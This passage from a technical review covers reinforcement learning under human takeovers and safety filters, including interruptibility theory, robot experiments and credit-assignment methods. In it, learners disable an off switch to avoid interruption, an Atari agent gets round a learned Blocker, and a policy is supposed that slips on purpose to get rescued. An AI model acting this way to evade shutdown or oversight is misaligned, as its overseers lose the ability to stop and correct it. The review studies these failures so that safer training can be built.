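where $I(s)$ is the probability of an interruption in situation $s$ and $\theta_t$ is a cap that starts below 1 and rises towards it. A learner is safely interruptible if $\pi$, left alone after all these interruptions, does as well in the long run as the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

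Two classic algorithms give different answers for the warehouse. Both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$, with the one-step update

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They differ only in the next action $a'$. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. Sarsa, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action, uses the action that came next in the record.

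Suppose the record lists "carry the box" and "shut down" as two different actions that the robot can take outside. The first earns 1 and the second 0. Q-learning values being outside at 1, the better of the two, and sends the robot out. Sarsa averages over what really followed, which gives 0.5, and keeps the robot in. (Both figures ignore discounting and the time a trip takes.)

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. To be safely interruptible, Sarsa only needs to sample the next action $a'$ in its update from the robot's own policy, regardless of what the human made the robot do. The critic in ThriftyDAgger samples $a'$ the same way.

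Both proofs require the learner to try every action in every situation infinitely often, so the cap $\theta_t$ has to stay below 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the cap to $1 - 1/\log t$. After a million steps, the system would still have to skip about one interruption in 14, which is a lot if the interruptions prevent accidents.

### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this from interruptions to any process that changes an action before it takes effect, including a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They add one element to the usual description of a task, the function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in situation $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. The policy as specified, $\pi$, is the virtual policy. The policy as executed is the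 empirical policy:

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s).$$

The two are the same except where a human on standby steps in. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, because a supervisor might inspect a network before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that lead to the same best policy in an ordinary task but can lead to different ones here.

| Objective | Typical learner | Next action $a'$ in the update | Response to overrides |
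|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | A sample from the policy as specified | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The one executed next | Steers away from states where overrides will cost reward |
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | None; it compares the total rewards of whole policies | Changes anything that raises the reward, including how it avoids an override now |

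In the first three rows, the record contains the executed action $a_t$ and what followed from it. This pair is correct no matter who chose the action, so an override at time $t$ does no harm, and overrides can do harm only through $a'$. For the slipping mug, empirical Sarsa uses the operator's rescue as $a'$, virtual Sarsa uses the policy's own "keep lifting", and Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, which may well be the rescue. The rescue's value is the right one for a policy that has learned to perform the rescue itself.

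An evolution strategy has no such update. It tries many slightly different policies and keeps those that receive more reward. That reward includes the effect of every override, so the strategy finds the best policy for a world in which the overrides continue.

Researchers had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether a method learns from its own current behaviour (on-policy) or can learn from any behaviour (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides. In an additional experiment, REINFORCE, the simplest of the popular policy-gradient methods, behaved unlike any of the four, and Langlois and Everitt left its analysis to future work.

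They proved that the estimates of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the correct values for the task without overrides, provided that the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa's exploration must also fade out over time. Empirical Sarsa also needs a stable solution to exist, which isn't guaranteed. In one counterexample, the supervisor overrides an action only if the policy *always* chooses it. The action looks best while the policy sometimes chooses something else, but looks bad once the policy commits to it.

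The visiting condition applies to executed actions. In ordinary training, occasionally choosing a random action is usually enough to meet it, but an override can replace the random action too.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in two small grid worlds designed by other researchers. In the first, the agent walks to a goal through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the off switch, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

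In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the moves it chooses. The random moves usually lead away from the goal. Here the designers want the agent to walk around the bottle.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
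| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each learner behaves correctly in only one of the two environments, because the supervisor and the whisky both change actions after the policy has chosen them, and a learning rule either accounts for such changes or doesn't. The record contains nothing that identifies the supervisor's changes as a safeguard and the whisky's as damage.

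Langlois and Everitt report 15 runs per learner and 100 million steps in the main text, but 10 runs of 10 million steps in the appendix. According to the appendix, all runs of a given learner ended with the same behaviour, although some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training in the off-switch world. The learners stored their estimates in tables, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how neural networks would behave. The learners also differed in line with the theory in a third task, in which a supervisor simulates the policy before letting it act.

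The designers can get both behaviours from Q-learning if they decide separately for each kind of change which action to record. If they record the move chosen after the whisky instead of the random one that replaced it, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment. It then learns that moves made after drinking rarely have their intended result, and it avoids the whisky. For the off switch, the designers record the executed action. This method works only if the change depends only on the policy's choice in the current state, so it can't cover a supervisor who inspects the policy as a whole.

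### Two routes and a wet ramp

Recording the wrong action can make a dangerous route look attractive. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route with a return of 6 or a shorter route across a wet ramp with a return of 10. On the ramp, it slips with probability 0.2. If it continues after a slip, it falls and the return is −100. A human always steps in and brakes, which makes the return 8.

First suppose the record credits the *proposed* action. After every slip, the policy proposes to continue, the human brakes, and the record shows "continue" followed by a return of 8. The short route then looks worth

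$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 8 = 9.6,$$

well above the safe route's 6. For the policy alone, it is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-100) = -12.$$

Q-learning offers no protection here, since it can ignore an override only if the record shows the override as a separate action.

If the record instead credits the return to the *executed* action, it shows "brake" followed by a return of 8 after a slip. This is correct, but the record contains no case of continuing after a slip, because the human always braked first. The learner's estimate of the value of continuing therefore comes from its initial value or from generalising from other situations.

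| | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue after a slip | 8 | Never observed | −100 |
| Brake after a slip | Never observed | 8 | 8, if the robot can brake as the human did |
| Short route | 9.6 | Depends on the guess for continuing | −12 if it continues, 9.6 if it brakes |

If the guess for continuing is 0, Q-learning ranks braking higher and values the short route at 9.6, which is correct because the robot will brake by itself. But a neural network might guess 10, because continuing across the ramp led to 10 in every run without a slip. Q-learning would then rank continuing higher, value the short route at 10 and get −12 when the human leaves. No amount of training under this supervision would correct the guess, because the robot never visits that state-action pair. For the same reason, the convergence proof doesn't apply.

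Real supervisors miss some slips. If the human catches a share $h$ of them, the short route looks worth

$$8 + 0.2\,\big[8h - 100(1-h)\big] = 21.6h - 12$$

when the record credits the proposed action. This exceeds 6 as soon as $h$ is above 5/6. A human who catches 95% of slips makes the route look worth 8.5, and more data only makes this estimate more precise. With the executed action recorded, the missed slips show directly that continuing costs 100. At 95%, the robot would fall once in 100 trips across the ramp on average, and even a single fall could be enough to teach a simple learner to brake. The executed record is therefore much better, but the missing fact still costs an accident, unless a simulator or an earlier log can supply it.

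Another option is to keep the proposed action and subtract a penalty from every rescued run. In this example, any penalty above 18 makes the safe route look better. Penalties can have side effects, such as the policy learning to avoid takeovers without doing its task.

### Which action should the learner store?

Testing these records across many training runs would take a great deal of human supervision. Researchers can instead use a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways to store an overridden step: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, and both actions as separate entries, with the penalty on the proposed one. In each case, the reward and the next state came from the executed action.

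In their main task, a simulated drone had to hold its position in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each and used two kinds of filter. One replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, and the other, called projection, with the nearest safe one.

Storing the proposed action with a penalty worked best under both filters. It led to the highest rewards and the fewest overrides, and it beat the average of the learners trained without a filter. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that random replacement is a problem for on-policy algorithms because it often substitutes an action the policy would hardly ever have chosen. The effect was prominent with PPO, a widely used on-policy method.

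A human takeover is more like replacement than projection, since the human may do something entirely different from what the policy proposed. But a human's correction is far more useful than a random safe action, so storing it may help more than it did in these tests.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives similar advice. An on-policy learner must store the proposed action, while an off-policy learner can store either one and may treat the filter as an expert to learn from. On-policy learners therefore have to train on the kind of record that made the short route look worth 9.6. This is harmless if the filter stays on, because 9.6 is then the correct value. Krasowski and colleagues kept their filters on throughout, so their rewards don't show how the policies would do alone. The number of overrides is a better indication, and by that measure the penalty also does better.

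### Human blocking in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a human supervisor and a penalty in three Atari games. They defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

1. For 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for its proposal.
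2. A neural network, the Blocker, trained on these decisions to recognise what the human would have blocked.
3. The Blocker took over, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

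The Blocker has to stay on because the trained Pong agent still attempted catastrophic actions, which it would have taken without the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues counted 0.012 attempts per game, or about one every 83 games. The attempts stopped when they turned off learning and always had the agent take its most probable action. With learning on, the probability of a forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

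They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier once it stops training on it. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new training data contain hardly any examples of the penalty, and the network gradually forgets it. A second group of agents received the penalties but were not blocked, except during an initial period of human oversight in Pong. These agents also kept causing occasional catastrophes. So an agent can remain dependent on a filter even when every override is recorded with a penalty.

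The Road Runner experiment revealed a different weakness. An agent can earn extra points in the game by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames an agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to catch it. An early version of the Blocker did not classify this as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

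The human time needed is the time per frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or 4.4 hours. If the agent had tried to enter the forbidden zone only once every 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A later study, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), trained more accurate blockers with the same amount of human time. In a small navigation task, blockers trained on data from a policy with a model of its environment were about 20% more accurate on average than those trained on data from a policy without one.

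### What happens when the filter is removed

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a filter in a two-player version of the game Snake, then tested them with and without it. The filter, called a shield, calculated the risk of a collision over the next few moves and blocked actions that were too risky. Some shields also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for agents whose reward encouraged them to cut off the other snake.

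| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The four policies perform almost identically with the shield on, but the one trained without it is clearly the best when the shield is off. The differences are too large to come from luck in the 1,000 games, though training runs can also differ by chance.

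Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent behind an ordinary shield never experiences the bad outcome of an unsafe action. The action can therefore look harmless, just as continuing after a slip does in the executed-action record. Penalties recovered only some of the lost wins, possibly because they mark single actions as bad while the agent still gets little practice in the dangerous positions it reaches once the shield is gone.

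In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the agents kept learning after the shield was gone. They had to reach goals or catch other robots in six grid worlds they could only partly see. Some agents lost the shield suddenly after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. For others, the probability that the shield was active fell gradually from 1 to 0. The violations below are averages across the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

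| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never a shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Carr and colleagues describe the agents that lost the shield suddenly as "overly reliant" on it. During learning, these agents broke the rules only in the last 4,000 episodes, when they had no shield. They broke them in 47% of those episodes, compared with 63% of episodes for agents that never had a shield.

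Gradual removal worked far better. While the shield is on most of the time, the agent can get into a dangerous position, experience the consequences of a bad action once, and still have the shield's help in most later episodes. This meets the visiting condition in practice. Orseau and Armstrong's cap does the same in the opposite order: interruptions are rare at first and become more frequent.

The two studies had different results on whether training with a shield is better than training without one if the shield will eventually be removed. Shielded training was worse in Snake but better in the grid worlds, even when the shield was removed suddenly. But the grid worlds rarely gave any reward, and unprotected agents often crashed before they could learn anything useful. The shield kept agents alive long enough to find the goal. The grid-world agents also had 4,000 more episodes to adjust,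 while the Snake policies were tested without further training.

None of this matters if the filter stays on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can do as well in the long run as one trained with the safety rules in mind, as long as the filter remains. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that rarely trigger it, a method that depends on using the same filter during and after training. A software filter can stay on indefinitely, but people usually train a robot under human supervision so that it can later work without the human.

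### Lacking a skill, overrating a risk, or asking for rescue

A policy that does badly once help is gone may simply have failed to learn how to recover. In experiments, the shielded Snake players and the grid-world agents that suddenly lost their shield had little or no experience of what the shield prevented, and they made more mistakes without it. These results can be explained without assuming that the policy valued being helped.

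A learner can also overrate a risky state because help usually arrives there, as in the example of the wet ramp. There is less evidence for this. All three Snake agents that trained with a shield in the version above tried to win by cutting off the other snake instead of staying away from it and collecting apples, as one would expect if the shield made a risky strategy more rewarding. But the reward encouraged that strategy anyway, and Könighofer and colleagues describe the behaviour without measuring the values behind it. Empirical Sarsa shows that overrides can change the value of a state, although in the off-switch world they lowered it. A direct test would compare the critic's estimate for a risky state with the return the policy gets from that state without help. The same comparison matters for real robots trained with takeovers, such as those using HIL-SERL.

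The robot on the ramp tolerates slips but has no reason to cause them, because a rescue is worth 8 and an unaided crossing 10. If the human instead carried the parcel the rest of the way and the return was 12, a learner that credits the proposed action could learn to slip on purpose to get help. Orseau and Armstrong mention this possibility alongside the more familiar worry that an agent might resist interruption, but they give no example of it.

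Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided intervention by disabling the off switch, and the Road Runner agent did so by finding a place where the Blocker failed. None of the experiments above reports a policy that provoked a rescue in order to benefit from it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Discovering Agents* that a system causes an outcome deliberately, rather than by accident, if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected that outcome differently. For the ramp, researchers could train one policy with rescues worth 12 and another with rescues worth 8. If only the first learned to slip more often than it had to, the slips would be a means of getting help.

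Researchers have to change the consequences before training, because a policy that no longer learns usually can't adapt to new ones. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system that adapts, and is therefore the agent, is often the training process together with the policy rather than the finished policy alone. To show that the policy itself seeks help, researchers would have to let it observe whether help is available, for instance through a light that is on whenever an operator is watching, and then check whether the policy slips more often when the light is on.

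## HIL-SERL and its successors: who earned the success after a takeover

Most of the override experiments used small simulated worlds with software filters. A real robot has to learn values from camera images and a few hours of practice, while a person takes over whenever they see fit. The best-known system for this is HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which Luo, Xu and colleagues presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Its critic receives the same reward whether the policy or the human completed the task. Several 2026 methods try to work out which steps deserve credit for that reward.

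### Two buffers and one reward

Before training, an operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The operator also collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one to train a small network to recognise success from camera images. During practice, this network gives a positive reward when the task looks complete and zero otherwise, with no input indicating who was in control.

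The robot then practises, and the operator can take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in all directions. HIL-SERL stores the steps in two buffers:

| Buffer | Demonstrations | Human steps during takeovers | Policy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration buffer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Practice buffer | No | Yes | Yes |

Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so takeovers make up a larger share of the training samples than of the log. In the example of the hundred mug attempts, the human controlled 900 of 10,000 steps. With 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the demonstration buffer would hold 2,900 steps and the practice buffer 10,000. Takeovers would then supply 20% of the training samples instead of 9%, and the learner would draw each takeover step about 4.4 times as often as each policy step.

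The critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s', a')\big].$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the policy even if a human was in control at that moment, as in ThriftyDAgger and virtual Sarsa.

### A perfect score without help

Luo, Xu and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train twelve skills, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most skills took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt took 6. Each finished policy succeeded in all of its 100 test trials. The imitation learning policies, mostly trained with HG-DAgger on the same number of episodes and takeovers, had an average success rate of 49.7%. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation learning.

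The harder skills depended heavily on the takeovers. When the researchers replaced the takeovers with extra demonstrations, 200 in total, success fell from 100% to 48% at inserting the memory card and from 100% to zero at assembling a car dashboard.

The share of time under human control fell to zero during training, so the policies had stopped relying on rescues by the end. The success curves before that point are harder to interpret because they include assisted completions. Luo, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger's true success rate was probably lower than its curve for this reason. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which introduces SiLRI, counts an episode as a success only if the robot completed it without any help.

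### How a rescue can raise the value of a mistake

In their training instructions, Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against "persistently providing long sparse interventions that lead to task successes". They write that such takeovers make the critic overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. They don't report measuring this effect. Their own operators did start with long takeovers, then moved to shorter ones as the policy improved.

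The update still has this problem even though it uses the policy's next action and not the human's. In the slipping mug example, the operator lowers the arm and the attempt succeeds, so the critic learns a value of perhaps 0.95 for lowering the arm in that situation. The policy would have kept lifting. The target for the step before the takeover therefore depends on the critic's value for continuing to lift while the mug slips, but the data contain no example of that because the operator had the controls.

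The network therefore has to extrapolate, as it did for continuing after a slip on the wet ramp, and the limit theorems on overrides again don't apply. Its estimate might be 0.60, because lifting went well in many other attempts and the one action tried in this situation led to success. The target for the previous step is then 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59, although the policy alone would have dropped the mug.

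Policy training makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards the actions with the critic's highest estimates, which tend to include overestimates. A quick takeover then prevents the failure that would have corrected the estimate.

This also explains why long takeovers are riskier. If the operator carries the mug all the way to the shelf, the data contains only human actions for the situations along the way. After a short correction, the policy acts again from a nearby situation, and its mistakes lower the estimates.

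As with Q-learning, the higher value is correct once the policy can perform the rescue itself.

#### Evidence that value crosses a takeover

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also report overestimated values in training with takeovers, especially on real robots, which kept returning to bad situations after repeated corrections. They suggest several causes that fit the account above, including the mismatch between human and policy actions and the policy's preference for high estimates. They also point out that a real robot collects data slowly relative to the number of training updates, so the critic trains many times on the same few steps. Their method discards the highest estimates when it computes targets.

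*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tests the spread of value more directly. It adds a bonus to the reward for every human step to encourage the policy to explore what the human showed it. With a single critic, the bonus spread backwards to the situations before takeovers, and the policy's success fell as the bonus grew. The researchers then used two critics. One included the bonus and trained the policy, while the other left it out and supplied the value of the next situation. With both critics, success stayed stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

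The targets in *Q-OIL* also use the policy's own next action, so this precaution doesn't stop value from crossing a takeover. But the test used a simulated human, and the value that leaked was an artificial bonus. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary success reward leaks.

HIL-SERL's value estimates can also be too low. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) maps these estimates and finds a narrow corridor of high values along the direct paths that operators took, with values near zero on either side. The policy consistently failed in a test that started away from the usual path. Rescues may therefore inflate values in states the human has visited while leaving them too low in other recoverable states.

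### Crediting every step with the final outcome

A critic can learn from how each episode ended instead of guessing about the next action. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) train their critic to predict the recorded return, which is the discounted reward that followed each step. They use no labels showing who was in control. If the mug reaches the shelf 50 steps after a bad grasp, the target for that grasp is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, whether the human or the policy carried the mug.

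Training on recorded returns directly credits the grasp with the success that came after the takeover. Unlimited data and a perfect network wouldn't fix this, because the return did follow the grasp. With HIL-SERL's update, the same error depends on a wrong value estimate, which enough experience of the policy acting alone would correct. But training on recorded returns keeps the critic's own estimates out of its targets, so errors don't compound in the same way.

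Despite the leak, the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes on a real robot that picked up and inserted a USB plug, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. Part of the reason may be that the policy learns by comparing actions. For each recorded situation, it imitates either the recorded action or the one it would take now, whichever has the higher estimated value. The values themselves can be wrong as long as the better action scores higher, as the handle grasp did in the hundred attempts.

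Wang and Wang leave a comparison of the two kinds of critic to future work. Without that comparison, the speed could come from the critic, the rule for choosing actions, or the policy learning short sequences of actions.

### PACT: lowering the target for the faulty segment

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep HIL-SERL's training process but reduce the credit for the policy's mistakes. They divide a rescued episode into normal behaviour, a faulty segment and the human's recovery. Their method, PACT, came out in June 2026 and works as follows:

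1. A small network learns to estimate progress from 20 demonstrations. Its training target is the share of the demonstration that has passed, so an image from the middle gets 0.5.
2. After a successful episode with a takeover, this network estimates the progress at every step. A faulty segment starts where progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when progress starts rising steadily again, or just before the takeover.
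3. At the first step of the takeover, the critic scores the human's action and the action the policy would have taken. If the policy's action scores higher, the difference becomes a penalty.
4. The critic's targets in the faulty segment go down by this penalty. The last step gets the full reduction, and earlier steps get less.
5. A separate loss moves the policy towards the human's action at the takeover and away from its own.

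In symbols, the new target for a step $t$ in the faulty segment is

$$y_t^{\text{new}} = y_t - e^{-3(t_r - t)/(t_r - t_a)}\,\max\big(Q(s_h, a_\pi) - Q(s_h, a_h),\, 0\big),$$

where $t_a$ and $t_r$ are the first and last steps of the segment and $s_h$ is the situation at the takeover. The actions $a_\pi$ and $a_h$ are the policy's and the human's. If the critic gives "keep lifting" 0.70 and "lower the arm" 0.55, the penalty is 0.15. The target falls by 0.15 at the end of the segment, by about 0.03 in the middle and by less than 0.01 at the start.

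The penalty is zero whenever the critic already scores the human's action higher. In the earlier example, the critic gave 0.95 to the operator's correction and 0.60 to the policy's action, so PACT would leave the targets unchanged. But the true value of the policy's action was close to zero. PACT corrects a critic that scores the mistake above the correction, but it doesn't remove all the credit the mistake gets from the rescue.

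The fault is also hard to locate. A rim grasp may look like progress until the mug slips, in which case the segment starts too late. People also react to visible trouble. In 24 training runs with eight participants, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers usually followed a stretch of stalled or reversed progress rather than a single bad action. PACT's progress model is therefore likely to detect when the trouble became visible, which could be well after the mistake that caused it.

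#### Five tasks on a real robot

The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on one robot arm.

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a block into a shape sorter | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| Picking out a banana | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Placing an aubergine on a plate | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% |

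The average share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. The definitions of success describe the finished task without reference to takeovers. But on the peg task, a human controlled 56% of HIL-SERL's steps while success was only 10%, so the success rates probably exclude assisted completions.

An experiment on the block task tested the method without each of its two parts. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the correction to the critic and 80% without the extra loss for the policy. This is fairly good evidence that the correction helps, though only on one task.

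#### A yardstick that includes the rescue

Liu and colleagues also checked whether PACT reduces overestimation. They compared the critic's estimates with the observed return in the faulty segments of rescued episodes that succeeded. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the task, and PACT's were too low by 0.04 to 0.15.

The observed return is a poor check on value estimates here because it includes the human's recovery. With a discount of 0.98, a success 50 steps later is worth 0.36, but if the policy would have failed without help, the correct value is zero. Compared with the observed return, an estimate of 0.42 would seem 0.06 too high and an estimate of 0.26 would seem 0.10 too low, when they are actually 0.42 and 0.26 too high.

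The choice of episodes has a separate effect. If a critic correctly predicted a mixture of successes and failures, its estimates would usually be below the returns of the successful episodes. HIL-SERL's estimates were, surprisingly, above them. The critic could still be correct, because by the end of training the policy may finish faster than it did in the recorded episode. Finishing in 40 steps instead of 50 would raise the correct value from 0.36 to 0.45, a difference about as large as the ones measured.

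These measurements therefore confirm that PACT lowers the estimates, but they can't show whether the lower estimates are closer to what the policy would achieve alone. To find out, the researchers would have to return the robot to the situation before the takeover and let it continue without help.

### HABC: no outcome label before the last takeover

Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning (HABC), by Fang and colleagues and also from June 2026, gives credit only to the part of an episode that the policy completed alone. It labels every step with the episode's outcome if nobody took over, and otherwise labels only the autonomous steps after the last takeover. Success in those steps is evidence about what the policy can do from the corrected situation, even though the whole episode still counts as assisted.

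The labels train one part of the critic to estimate the probability of success. Another part learns from successful policy and human segments to estimate how many steps remain until completion. The system combines both estimates into a weight for each successful autonomous step, and the policy imitates steps with higher weights more strongly. The policy also imitates human corrections, whatever the outcome.

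Fang and colleagues tested each checkpoint, a saved version of the policy, in 50 trials on three two-armed tasks.

| | Marker into pouch | Bottle into paper bag | Three items into snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, same training budget as the other methods | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best result after further training | 92% | 88% | 38% |

With the equal budget, HABC had the highest success rate on every task, though its gain on the snack bag was only five trials out of 50, which could be chance. The final row reports the best checkpoint after more rounds of practice, with an added rule that also weights the human's corrections. Picking the best of several noisy results slightly inflates the success rate, but not by enough to explain a rise from 36% to 92%.

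Keeping the policy's mistakes out of the training data doesn't guarantee a better policy. One of the other methods trained on equal parts demonstrations and human corrections and ignored everything the policy did, so, like HG-DAgger, it can't credit the policy for a human's rescue. It still did worse than the starting policy on two of the three tasks, the pouch and the snack bag. Fang and colleagues think the equal mix gave too much weight to situations in which a human had taken over.

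#### What the credit rule contributes

No experiment isolates the effect of HABC's credit rule. The closest comparison is with a simplified version of the method that trained the VLA π\*0.6. This baseline has no such rule, but it also uses a different critic and discards steps below a threshold, while HABC gives them a lower weight. Any of these differences could explain the result. A direct test would train HABC twice on the same episodes, once with its rule and once with the final outcome as the label for every autonomous step.

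The test would be worth running because the rule may introduce the kind of bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned can come from deleting interrupted runs. If the operator takes over and completes the task, no autonomous stretch follows, so the episode supplies no outcome labels and the critic learns from too few failures.

Let $s$ be the policy's success rate without help and $q$ the share of failures that the operator rescues. The labelled episodes then suggest a success rate of

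$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-q)}.$$

For the paper bag, $s$ was 0.44 at the start and $q$ was about 0.5, which gives 0.61. Counting every rescue as a success would have given 0.72, so the rule removes only some of the inflation.

An overall increase may not matter much, since HABC's weights depend on how an action changes the estimate. The bias is more serious if operators rescue some mistakes more often than others. Suppose a robot can approach a glass quickly or slowly, and each approach fails 40 times in 100. The quick failures look dangerous, so the operator rescues 36 of them but only four of the slow ones. The labels would include 60 successes and four failures for the quick approach, a success rate of 94%, and 60 successes and 36 failures for the slow one, a rate of 63%. The critic would rate the quick approach higher, although the two are equally reliable.

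The same problem affects episodes with several takeovers. If the policy resumes, makes another mistake and needs a second rescue, the stretch between the rescues gets no label. Selecting data by what happened after a step removes failures that the critic needs to learn from, whereas selecting by what happened before it does little harm because the critic estimates value from that step onwards.

#### Treating a takeover as the end

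*ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias in a robot system for tasks such as inserting plugs and wiping whiteboards. It keeps the autonomous steps before a takeover but treats the last one as the end of a segment, so the critic's target for that step is just the reward, which is zero, with no estimate of future reward added. The human's steps train the policy by imitation but are not used to train the critic. A new segment begins when the policy resumes control.

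For the critic, a takeover is then worth as much as a failure. The hundred mug attempts show how the three rules differ, assuming no discount and that every rescue was necessary:

| Rule for credit | Start of the attempt | Grasp by the handle | Grasp by the rim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step gets the final outcome | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| No label before a takeover | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Value ends at the takeover | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
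| Correct values for the policy alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The third rule is correct in this example only because every takeover was necessary. If ten of the 30 takeovers were precautions and the policy would have succeeded without them, the correct value at the start is 0.70, and the rule's estimate is too low. The rule's advantage is that its error depends on unnecessary takeovers, which the operators could mark in the log. Wang and colleagues report a higher autonomous success rate than with imitation of human corrections alone, but they don't test the cut-off separately either.

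Both rules also depend on knowing when the trouble began. In *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of failures five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of their marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds. *ValueFormer* (2026), which trains a failure detector on takeovers, marks trouble as starting 1.5 seconds before the human steps in. It leaves the preceding 3.5 seconds out of that part of training because it is unclear whether the robot was already in trouble then.

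### ReF-HIL: ranking the mistakes and marking lost causes

In *ReF-HIL* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues use takeovers to make two different corrections. They first train a separate set of critics, mainly on successful human experience. These critics supply a reference action for each situation and estimate its value. The main critic then learns the value of the reference action and how much better or worse any other action is.

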